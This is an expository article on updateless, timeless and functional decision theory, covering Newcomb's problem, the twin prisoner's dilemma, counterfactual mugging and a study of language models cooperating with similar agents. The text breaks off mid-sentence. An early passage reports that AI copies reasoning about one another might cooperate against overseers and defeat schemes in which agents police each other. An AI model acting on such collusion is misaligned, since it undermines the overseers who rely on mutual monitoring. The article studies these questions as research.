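# Updateless and timeless decision theory: how an AI agent that is unsure of its situation should choose its output

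## The problem: choosing an output without knowing where one is

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and timeless decision theory (TDT) are closely related theories of rational choice for an agent whose decision procedure operates in more than one place, because the agent has copies or because someone has simulated or predicted it. The computer engineer Wei Dai and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set them out in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Philosophers had already argued for decades over puzzles in which a choice is correlated with things it does not cause. Dai and Yudkowsky approached these puzzles with the aim of programming an AI, whose decision procedure they would have to write before knowing which situations it would face.

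In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must decide which output string, Y, to return. Answering "Run S" doesn't solve the problem, because the question is what S should be.

Dai treats the world as a program, P, that calls S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X receives Y, and one can trace how this affects the rest of its run. Programs that never call S can also depend on its output. Suppose another program uses a subroutine that somebody else wrote, but that gives the same output as S for every input. Choosing Y as the output of S on X then also determines what the other subroutine returns on X. The dependence can also be partial, since the other subroutine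 might match S on only some inputs or reproduce only the first bit of its output.

The agent may not know which program its world is, so Dai gives it a list of possible programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, with a probability for each and preferences about how they run. When the agent receives input X, it looks for the places where these programs call its own program, S, with X. It may find several. Because these calls all have the same input, the agent can't use X to tell which one it is. This is called self-locating uncertainty, and it can remain even if the agent knows every line of the world's program. Dai's agent doesn't need to resolve it, because the agent chooses what S returns on X, and that output is the same for every one of these calls.

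People seldom face this problem in a pure form. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, while anyone with access to an AI system's code or weights can duplicate or inspect it. They also see a safety problem for some proposals to control AI by having several agents police one another, on the assumption that each will act in its own interest and report the others. Agents that reason about their own copies might instead cooperate against the overseers.

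### Probabilities, policies and predictors

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option. An option with a one-in-ten chance of a utility of 50, and otherwise a utility of 0, has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility would choose a certain utility of 6 over it. The agent maximises expected utility in every theory below, but the theories differ in which probabilities they use to weight the average.

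One of Dai's examples uses an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Balls are drawn without replacement, and before each draw an AI has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. Before the first draw, the AI gives red a probability of 1/2, which is its prior. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the probability for the next draw becomes 4/9, which is its posterior. Moving from the prior to the posterior is called updating.

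A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. For the urn, a policy might be to report 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 5/9 after one white ball, 3/8 after two red balls, and so on for every possible history. The ex ante optimal policy is the one that ranks highest under the prior, before anything has happened.

A predictor is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of the agent's output. The subject does not depend on magic, though many readers get that impression because its thought experiments often use an infallible predictor called Omega. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. In Dai's picture, such programmers are a part of P whose behaviour depends on S,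 though they need not run S to make their forecast.

### From causal to updateless decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the standard theory among academic decision theorists. A CDT agent updates on what it has observed and then takes the act with the best expected effects. When comparing acts, it holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including any predictions already made.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also updates first, then takes the act it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It judges each act by everything good or bad that the act is evidence for, whether or not the act would cause it.

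Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the gap with an agent who can pick up either a one-dollar bill or a hundred-dollar bill. News that she picked up the single dollar would suggest that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who pays a thousand dollars for one-dollar bills. If one simply made her take the single dollar, she would be 99 dollars poorer. EDT works with the first kind of thought and CDT with the second. In symbols, with U for utility, x for the input received and E[ ] for an expected value:

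CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(act = a), x]

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | act = a, x]

The bar means "given". The "do" means setting the act from outside, so that the act still has its effects but gives no evidence about its causes.

TDT changes what the agent takes itself to be choosing. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary he posted on 19 August in reply to Dai, compressed the theory into one instruction: choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, including every other run or simulation of it. He asks the reader to imagine two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each working out 123 times 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the other display shows, although neither calculator affects the other. Two runs of one decision procedure stand in the same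 relation, and a TDT agent relies on it when comparing its options:

TDT: choose the a that maximises Σ U(o) × P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of the universe)

The sum is over the outcomes o. The box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow", and evaluating it requires a causal graph in which the computation's output has its own node.

A TDT agent still updates, in that it treats what it has observed as settled and compares its options given that. Yudkowsky wrote in the same summary that TDT had open problems, and that Dai and another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, might have solved one of them with UDT. In a fuller account, *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that evidential and causal decision-makers would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems if they could.

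Dai's original proposal, which now goes by the name UDT1.0, leaves out the updating step. For each possible output Y, the agent works out how likely the various ways for the world to run would be if S returned Y on X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility by its prior:

UDT1.0: choose the Y that maximises Σ P(E if S(X) = Y) × U(E)

Here E specifies a complete history for each program on the agent's list, and the sum runs over all such E. The theory is updateless because the agent does not discard the possibilities that X excludes when it receives X, so the list includes programs in which X never occurs. The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a theory of how to be uncertain about facts of mathematics and logic. Dai called finding such a theory an open problem, along with faithfully translating human preferences into preferences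 about programs.

In February 2010 Dai revised the theory. Under UDT1.1 the agent sets its input aside, searches through whole policies, and only then looks up what the winning policy assigns to the input it has:

UDT1.1: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(E if S follows π) × U(E), then return π(X)

The change matters because UDT1.0 selects one best output at a time, so it can fail when copies of an agent need to give different answers.

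Soares and Fallenstein divide UDT into two ideas. The first is policy selection, which the philosopher David Gauthier had advocated in 1994. The second is that an agent considering a different choice should imagine its decision algorithm producing a different output, not just one particular machine moving differently. They credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with reaching this idea independently. An agent can adopt either idea without the other. A CDT agent that picked whole policies would be updateless but would still ignore its copies, while a TDT agent takes its copies into account but updates.

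Functional decision theory (FDT) is the name under which Yudkowsky and Soares presented this family of theories to philosophers in 2017. Their formula resembles the one for CDT, with a different thing inside the "do":

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is now the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including mathematical dependence. The agent sets the output of its decision function on input x, not its physical act, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. The observation x appears in the formula only to identify which output to set; the agent does not use it to rule anything out. So FDT as printed handles observations as UDT1.0 does and builds hypotheticals from a graph as TDT does. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that searches over policies, as UDT1.1 does. They also concede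 that nobody knows in general how to construct G. In the worked problems of this literature, the author of the problem supplies it by hand.

### When updating and policy choice agree

For most choices none of this makes any difference. Soares and Fallenstein remark that conditioning on what one has observed is usually the best policy, and the urn shows why. Dai scores the AI's forecasts by a logarithmic rule: after each draw the AI receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Let q be the probability of red that its policy reports after one red ball. The only part of the prior expected score for the second forecast that q affects is

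1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

The 1/2 is the prior probability that the first ball is red. The expression in brackets is largest at q = 4/9, and multiplying it by 1/2 doesn't change that. The histories that begin with a white ball contribute the same amount whatever q is, so they don't affect the choice of q either. Updating deletes those histories and divides out the 1/2, so an AI reports 4/9 whether or not it updates first.

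The general case has the same shape. Write V(x, y) for the expected utility of returning y once x has arrived. The prior expected utility of a policy π is then

Σ P(x) × V(x, π(x))

with one term for each possible input. If the terms are independent, the agent can maximise them one at a time, and the best policy is just the collection of best updated choices. Independence requires that P(x), the chance of receiving each input, does not vary with the policy. It also requires that V(x, y) does not vary with what the policy assigns to other inputs. Both hold if nobody's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in other situations. A predictor can upset the first by deciding, on the strength of a forecast, whether x ever reaches the agent. It can upset the second by paying out after x according to what the agent would have done after some other input.

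When the terms do depend on one another, Soares and Fallenstein hold that policy selection has the advantage, because an agent that selects policies can always pick the policy of conditioning on its observations, while an agent that always conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. This is hard to dispute when policies are evaluated by the prior, because the best policy's value cannot be lower than that of any other policy. But it doesn't explain why an agent that has since learned more should still care about an average weighted by the prior, and much of the argument over updateless theories is about that question.

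Whether updating and policy choice lead to the same output is a separate question from whether CDT and EDT do. An agent that has observed nothing has nothing to update on, but CDT and EDT can still recommend opposite acts, because they have different accounts of what else would change if the agent acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT coincide when the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision function behind the act. Someone forecasting the act is enough to break that condition, even if the agent observes nothing.

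### A chatbot that cannot verify who is writing

Suppose that 1,000 people send a chatbot the same message, and that the chatbot has no means of checking who any of them are. If it answers, 990 of them each gain a benefit of 1. The other 10 misuse the answer, and each does harm h. If it refuses, nothing happens, for a total of 0. The chatbot cannot answer the 990 and refuse the 10, because it receives the same X from all of them. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable situations an information set. The value of answering is

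990 × 1 − 10 × h

With h = 50, the total is 990 − 500 = +490, so answering is better. With h = 200, the total is 990 − 2,000 = −1,010, so refusing is better. The break-even point is h = 99. Answering a random half of the messages would give half the total, and other shares scale the same way, so no random share does better than the better of answering all or none.

An updating chatbot reaches the same decision by considering a single conversation. It assigns a 1% probability to this sender misusing the answer, so the expected value of answering is 0.99 − 0.01 × h. This is +0.49 in the first case and −1.01 in the second, a thousandth of each total. The condition for agreement holds because no sender acts on a forecast of the chatbot's output and the effects of the answers add up.

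The same exercise appears in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published on 22 January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of them are probably curious or concerned about safety, the information is easy to find, and it gives little help to the few who mean harm. In the terms used above, h is small, and Anthropic concludes that answering is probably fine. A request for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases is a different input, and Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant about it because it seeks something more plainly harmful. Anthropic reasons that because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

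Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. If everyone else gains a benefit of 1, refusing is better once h exceeds 999 or 999,999 respectively. Anthropic also accepts that some tasks are fine to carry out even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. If 600 of the 1,000 senders did harm of 0.5 each, answering would still be better by 400 − 300 = 100. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning about a crowd, and a chatbot that updated on each message would accept it. Thinking in policies here guards against the practical mistake of picturing one particular sender and answering as if nobody else had sent the same words.

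A small change to the example makes the two ways of reasoning lead to different choices. Suppose h is still 50, but there are 20 more people who would misuse the answer and who write only if they expect to get one. They make this forecast from the company's published rules, before any conversation starts. If the chatbot's policy is to answer, and they foresee this, there are 30 misusers and the total is 990 − 30 × 50 = −510. If its policy is to refuse, the 20 stay away and the total is 0, so refusing is now the better policy.

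A CDT chatbot looking at one message treats the forecasts as past and beyond its influence. If it believes that the 20 foresaw a refusal and stayed away, it again finds 10 misusers among 1,000 senders, so an answer to this message is worth +0.49 and it answers. But forecasters who can follow its reasoning will have foreseen that answer, and the 20 will be among the senders after all. If it believes that instead, an answer is worth −510/1,020, or −0.5, so it refuses, which forecasters could also have foreseen. Each belief leads it to a choice that is evidence against that belief. A TDT or UDT chatbot avoids this problem because it treats the forecast as varying with its output. It compares a world in which it answers and 30 misusers have written with a world in which it refuses and 20 of them never wrote, and it refuses.

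## Two runs of one computation: Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is the simplest case of a choice that somebody has already predicted. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor examines it and puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to one-box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the agent cares only about the money.

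An EDT agent asks how well agents who make each choice can expect to do:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

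A CDT agent reasons that its act cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If it assigns probability p to that box being full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and however accurate the predictor is.

Defenders of two-boxing know that one-boxers end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version with transparent boxes and holds that taking both is rational, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and someone standing in front of the boxes still gains $1,000 by taking both.

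In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a CDT agent miscalculates its payoff because it estimates its chance of getting the million from the base rate, as though its choice had no connection with the prediction. If half of all participants one-box, half of the opaque boxes are full, and such an agent expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, although two-boxers average $11,000. A CDT agent that knows it is a two-boxer can avoid this error by setting p, the probability that the opaque box is full, to 0.01. It then correctly expects $11,000 from two-boxing, but it values one-boxing at $10,000, while one-boxers average $990,000. The two sides disagree about whether that $10,000 is a mistake.

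### TDT's graph, step by step

TDT evaluates acts by the same method as CDT but applies it to a different causal graph. A causal graph has a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow wherever one fact influences another. To work out what would follow from changing a node's value, the agent cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the new value, and recomputes everything downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this method, which Yudkowsky calls surgery.

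The agent begins with an ordinary causal graph of the problem. Its starting state, meaning its source code and inputs, influences the predictor's examination, which influences the prediction and so the contents of the box. The starting state also influences the agent's act, and the act and the contents of the box together determine the payout. CDT cuts the arrow from the starting state to the act, so the contents of the box stay the same whichever act the agent supposes it takes.

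The agent then adds a node for the unknown output of its own decision computation. Yudkowsky argues for this node using the two calculators on Mars and Venus. Suppose an engineer inspects both machines completely before they leave Earth, but does not do the multiplication. Under the standard rules for causal graphs, once she knows every common cause of the two displays, her remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of her uncertainty about the other. Yet she could still learn what the Venus display shows by reading the one on Mars. The graph must therefore contain a common ancestor that she has not observed, and Yudkowsky takes it to be the answer to the multiplication. This node also behaves like a hidden cause when the machines are unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and another shows 56,086, she will conclude that the answer is probably 56,088. An agent that has read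 its own code and the predictor's is in the engineer's position. It still does not know what it will choose, and its uncertainty about its choice is correlated with its uncertainty about what is in the box.

Next, the agent conditions on its starting state. This removes correlations that come from its background and not from the choice. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent that treats smoking as evidence of the gene will abstain, although abstaining cannot remove the gene. A TDT agent already knows that it wants to smoke, and its decision provides no further evidence about the gene, so it smokes. This works only if the agent knows itself well enough. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the gene might merely strengthen a desire that everyone has, so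 people could observe their own desire without knowing whether they carry the gene. Yudkowsky had already conceded that his formulation of the theory does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own utility function.

Two chains now lead from the new node to the money:

output of the computation → act → payout

output of the computation → prediction → opaque box → payout

Finally, the agent sets the output to each possible value. If it sets the output to "one box", it takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payout is $990,000. If it sets the output to "both boxes", it takes both, the probability of a full box falls to 0.01, and the expected payout is $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but this agent calculated them by changing only what lies downstream of the output. It inferred nothing about what lies upstream, such as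 that one-boxing must have seemed better if the output was "one box".

### When the predictor does not run the computation

This result depends on the arrow from the output to the prediction, and whether that arrow belongs in the graph depends on how the predictor works. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) uses this point to defend two-boxing in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He thinks 57 years of debate failed to produce agreement because philosophers left the predictor's method vague. A realistic predictor could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. It could examine participants, look up facts such as their age, birthplace and grades, and use statistical patterns in how similar people choose. Participants would then have ample time to think after the predictor had filled the boxes. Neal argues that in such a case it is rational to take both.

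Neal reaches the opposite answer for a nearly perfect predictor. He thinks the only way to predict that well is to simulate the participant's thoughts, and a simulated participant could not tell that it was simulated. CDT then recommends one-boxing. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation, and wants the real participant to be paid in either case. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the million to go into the box, which is worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 in expectation. If it is real, two-boxing gains an extra $1,000, which is worth 1/2 × $1,000 = $500. When the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that a participant may do best by choosing at random.

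TDT may agree with Neal about the statistical predictor. That predictor makes its forecast from birthplace and grades, without running or analysing the participant's reasoning, so if the participant knows those facts, the graph may need no arrow from output to prediction. Without the arrow, TDT also recommends two-boxing. If some correlation remains after the participant has taken into account everything known about the starting state, then by Yudkowsky's argument the graph would need the arrow after all. Human participants rarely know enough about themselves to tell whether any correlation remains.

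TDT and Neal's version of CDT also both one-box when the predictor runs a simulation, but for different reasons. The CDT agent one-boxes because it might be the simulation. A TDT agent one-boxes even if it is certain it is the real participant, and even if the predictor worked out its choice by analysing its code without running it. No one can yet simulate a human participant as Neal's predictor does, but a predictor that has an AI's code can run it.

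### Two identical programs

The prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second player. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and each wants only to maximise its own payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 for the agent, 2 for the other | 0 for the agent, 3 for the other |
| Agent defects | 3 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 for the agent, 1 for the other |

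In the twin version, two copies of the same program receive the same input and play once. Each knows the other is a copy.

A CDT agent assigns some probability q to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so both copies defect and each receives 1.

A TDT agent draws a causal graph with a node for each copy's starting state, arrows from these nodes to the two acts, and arrows from the acts to the payoffs. It knows both starting states but not what the program will return, so it adds one node for the output of the shared computation, with an arrow to each act. It then conditions on the starting states and compares its payoffs under each setting of the output node. Because this node determines both acts, the copies always act alike, and the agent receives 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.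 Both copies therefore cooperate.

Neal also applies CDT here and concludes that players should defect. He argues that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma resembles what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, a simplified version he designed to make causal intuitions easier to apply. This is plausible for two strangers who happen to think alike, but much harder to accept for two runs of one deterministic program, because when one copy returns "cooperate", the other must too.

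### When two programs count as one computation

Exact copies are the easy case. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know how to draw the graph for computations that are only loosely correlated, or for a computation that reasons about another abstractly without simulating it.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher raised the question in a reply to Yudkowsky, using a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between them. Drescher agreed that both men carry out a common decision computation at some level of abstraction, and that this would let them both cooperate. But he hesitated to identify himself with that computation, because each man wanted points for himself and the shared computation included no preference for either. He preferred to start from himself as a particular physical agent, ask what would be true if he cooperated, and infer Yudkowsky's cooperation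 from that. He thought the two formulations were equivalent. Neither specifies how different two reasoners can be before their choices are no longer linked.

Another case, from the comments on *Ingredients*, shows that an agent can do better by breaking the link. The agent submits a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The TDT programs know which program the agent has submitted, but in any given game they assign a probability of 1/2 to facing it and 1/2 to facing another TDT program. Suppose the agent submits a CDT program, which always defects. A TDT program's expected payoff from cooperating is 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, because another TDT program would cooperate too. Its expected payoff from defecting is 1, because then everyone defects. So it cooperates,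 and the CDT program gets 6 against it. A submitted TDT program would have got only 5, so even an agent that follows TDT should submit the CDT program.

Yudkowsky answered that he had designed TDT for problems in which the other party responds directly to the agent's decision. In this case the TDT programs respond to how the submitted program's decision depends on theirs. He also suggested that the TDT programs might defect against everyone whenever somebody submits a CDT program, to remove the incentive to submit one. That raises the question of whose strategy comes first, which he listed as another open problem.

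### Drescher's objection

Drescher then found a fault in the definition of dependence. Yudkowsky had told him that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets the agent infer new facts about D's output. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) describes a case in which this definition makes a digit of pi depend on the agent's choice.

Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor uses an infallible simulation to find out whether the agent would one-box on seeing the million. It also checks whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The digit is too far along for the agent to compute, so the agent gives a probability of 1/10 to its being zero. The predictor puts the million in the box if the agent would one-box or the digit is zero, but not both. An agent that would one-box therefore finds the million with probability 0.9, and one that would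 two-box finds it with probability 0.1. If both agents take the $1,000 when the other box is empty, the one-boxer expects $900,100 and the two-boxer expects $101,000.

An agent that sees the million knows that exactly one of the two conditions holds. If it supposes that it one-boxes, it can infer that the digit is not zero, and if it supposes that it two-boxes, it can infer that the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on the agent's choice, so the agent recomputes it along with everything else that depends on that choice. Because the recomputed digit differs between the two suppositions, the box is full under both. The agent compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing and takes both boxes. An agent that reasons this way will usually find the box empty.

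Yudkowsky accepted that this part of the theory was unfinished and proposed two repairs. One was a complete graph of mathematics, showing which facts make which other facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat what the agent learns by observation differently from what it learns by mathematical reasoning. The agent looked at a box and learned from it that exactly one condition holds, so the graph should have arrows to the box from both the agent's choice and the digit. Supposing a different choice then changes the box but not the digit. His general rule was that wherever the agent's decision computation has already finished running, the agent should draw a physical node for the result and let later events descend from that node. Without such a rule, he wrote, the agent's choice would be correlated with things like the price of fish.

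He noticed that the rule also covered a different case. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma as "Agent X", and that Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor learned of the match by checking both answers, so no common computation produced them, and Yudkowsky concluded that the agent should defect. Some readers replied that if the choices are sure to match, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and the agent should pick the better one. But cooperating would not change what is on the paper, so it would only make the predictor's statement false.

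Drescher doubted that anyone could draw Yudkowsky's line between observation and mathematics. A person who reads a theorem prover's output has learned a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. The predictor could also calculate from the laws of physics and the universe's initial conditions that the box will be full, and tell the agent so while the agent's eyes are closed. The agent would then know a mathematical fact about the box without having observed it. Drescher concluded that specifying which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary amounts to solving the whole problem of counterfactuals again. Yudkowsky himself called the rule a bit ad hoc. It gives the answers he wanted in both cases, but he had no independent reason for drawing the line there.

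### Conditioning on one's own action

A group led by researchers at Google has tried to get cooperation between similar agents without asking what would follow if a fixed computation gave another output. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that does not know which program it is running. It spreads its probabilities over possible "universes", each of which is a program that generates the agent's own actions as well as everything it observes, including other agents. To evaluate an action, it updates these probabilities as if it had just learned that it would take that action:

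value of a = Σ w(λ | h, a) × Q(λ, h, a)

The sum runs over the universes λ. The weight w is the probability of λ given the agent's history h and the action a, and Q is the agent's expected reward in that universe.

Suppose an agent facing the prisoner's dilemma above considers four possible universes. It assigns probability 0.45 to both players cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the two universes in which their actions differ. Given that it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. If it assigned 0.25 to each universe instead, it could infer nothing about the other player's action from its own. Cooperating would then have an expected payoff of 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect.

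Meulemans and colleagues measure this coupling by dividing the probability of a universe by the product of the separate probabilities of the agent's policy and its environment, then taking the logarithm. For the universe in which both cooperate, this gives log(0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)) = log 1.8 in the first case and log 1 = 0 in the second. They argue that a sensible prior will be coupled, because a universe whose inhabitants share code takes less code to describe. They prove that a Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, always couples the agent with its environment, and that for some pairs the coupling is arbitrarily strong.

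In this framework, the agent doesn't know which program it is and treats its action as evidence about that. It needs no logical counterfactual, because it never has to suppose that a known program returns something it doesn't return. Meulemans and colleagues classify this as a form of EDT. It therefore lacks the step by which TDT tries to separate a shared computation from a shared background. They acknowledge that their measure would register any coupling in the prior, whether or not it comes from similar reasoning.

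An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may also wrongly believe that departing from its usual policy would show that it lives in a universe with poor rewards. It then never departs from the policy and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs of this kind makes that policy the agent's best response. Their ideal agents are also impossible to compute, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The framework precisely models cooperation between similar agents, but a real agent can't use it to determine how similar another agent is.

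### Telling language models that they are alike

Deployed AI systems seldom have proof that they face an exact copy of themselves, but someone might tell them that the other player is similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond to this information. They gave each model a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

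Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80%, but cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

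The models' written reasoning helps explain where they switched. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most often assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperating at score s is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s), and cooperating is better only above 75%. With scores in steps of ten percentage points, these thresholds would produce switches at 60% and 80%, the two ends of the observed range. Kundu and colleagues also had another model label the reasoning, and the labels showed self-interest throughout and little concern for the players' combined welfare. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker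 beyond its influence, as a CDT agent would.

So most of these models can carry out the calculation that favours cooperation between similar agents. They were much worse at judging whether to use the score in it. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models what the score was based on, which in some runs was random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that such a score was meaningless, and when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A TDT agent would need to know whether the two players' choices in this game come from a common computation, and matching coin tosses are not evidence that they do.

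The models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Kundu and colleagues computed one set of similarity scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The answers differed so much that the models defected almost every time, and their average payoff was 1.016, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model read the other's answers and explanations and rated the similarity itself, the average payoff rose to 1.62. The models and their test answers were the same in both cases, but the models cooperated more in the second because they rated one another as more alike than their answers were.

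## Paying after a lost coin toss: counterfactual mugging

TDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent chooses before it learns the outcome. They disagree when the agent already knows that it has lost a bet. In the standard example, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls one way, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it falls the other way, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it judges that the agent would have handed over the $100 after losing. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, when it is told that it has lost.

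Dai wrote the case out as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The AI starts with $100. If the coin falls heads, the program calls S, the AI's decision algorithm, with the input "heads", and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin falls tails, the program doesn't call S at all. It runs the predictor's routine, which forecasts what S would return on the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". (In Nesov's original, tails is the losing side.) With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

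| | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

### How accurate the predictor must be

Dai says only that the AI should pay if its doing so makes the right forecast more likely by a large enough margin. The margin turns out to be small. Suppose the predictor judges correctly with probability a, whichever way the agent would act. The expected balances are then

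Pay: 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × ($100 + a × $10,000) = $50 + $5,000a

Refuse: 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × ($100 + (1 − a) × $10,000) = $5,100 − $5,000a

Paying is better when $10,000a exceeds $5,050, which means a must exceed 0.505. A predictor that is right 60% of the time is accurate enough, since paying is then worth $3,050 and refusing is worth $2,100.

Whether paying is worthwhile depends on how much more often the predictor expects payment from agents who would pay than from agents who would refuse, even if it judges one kind of agent better than the other. If that difference is m, paying gains 1/2 × m × $10,000 on average and costs 1/2 × $100. The halves cancel because the coin is fair, so m has to exceed 0.01. If the coin fell heads 99% of the time, paying would gain 0.01 × m × $10,000 and cost 0.99 × $100, so the predictor would have to be nearly perfect, with m above 0.99.

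These figures treat utility as equal to dollars, as Dai does. If the agent's utility were the logarithm of its balance, even UDT would keep the $100, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### What each theory calculates after heads

Suppose again that the predictor is perfect, and that the agent has just learned that the coin fell heads.

A CDT agent conditions on heads and compares the effects of its two acts. Paying leaves it with $0 and refusing leaves it with $100, so it refuses.

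An EDT agent conditions on heads and then on each act. Paying would be strong evidence that the predictor expected it to pay, but the forecast affects the agent's balance only after tails, which the agent has ruled out. So it too compares $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, and refuses.

A TDT agent chooses the output of its computation, and in its graph that output affects both its act and the forecast. But the agent has also conditioned on having lost the coin toss, so the forecast makes no difference to its balance. It again compares losing $0 if it refuses with losing $100 if it pays, so it refuses.

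A UDT agent uses the input "heads" only to identify which output it is choosing. Both sides of the coin keep their prior probability of 1/2:

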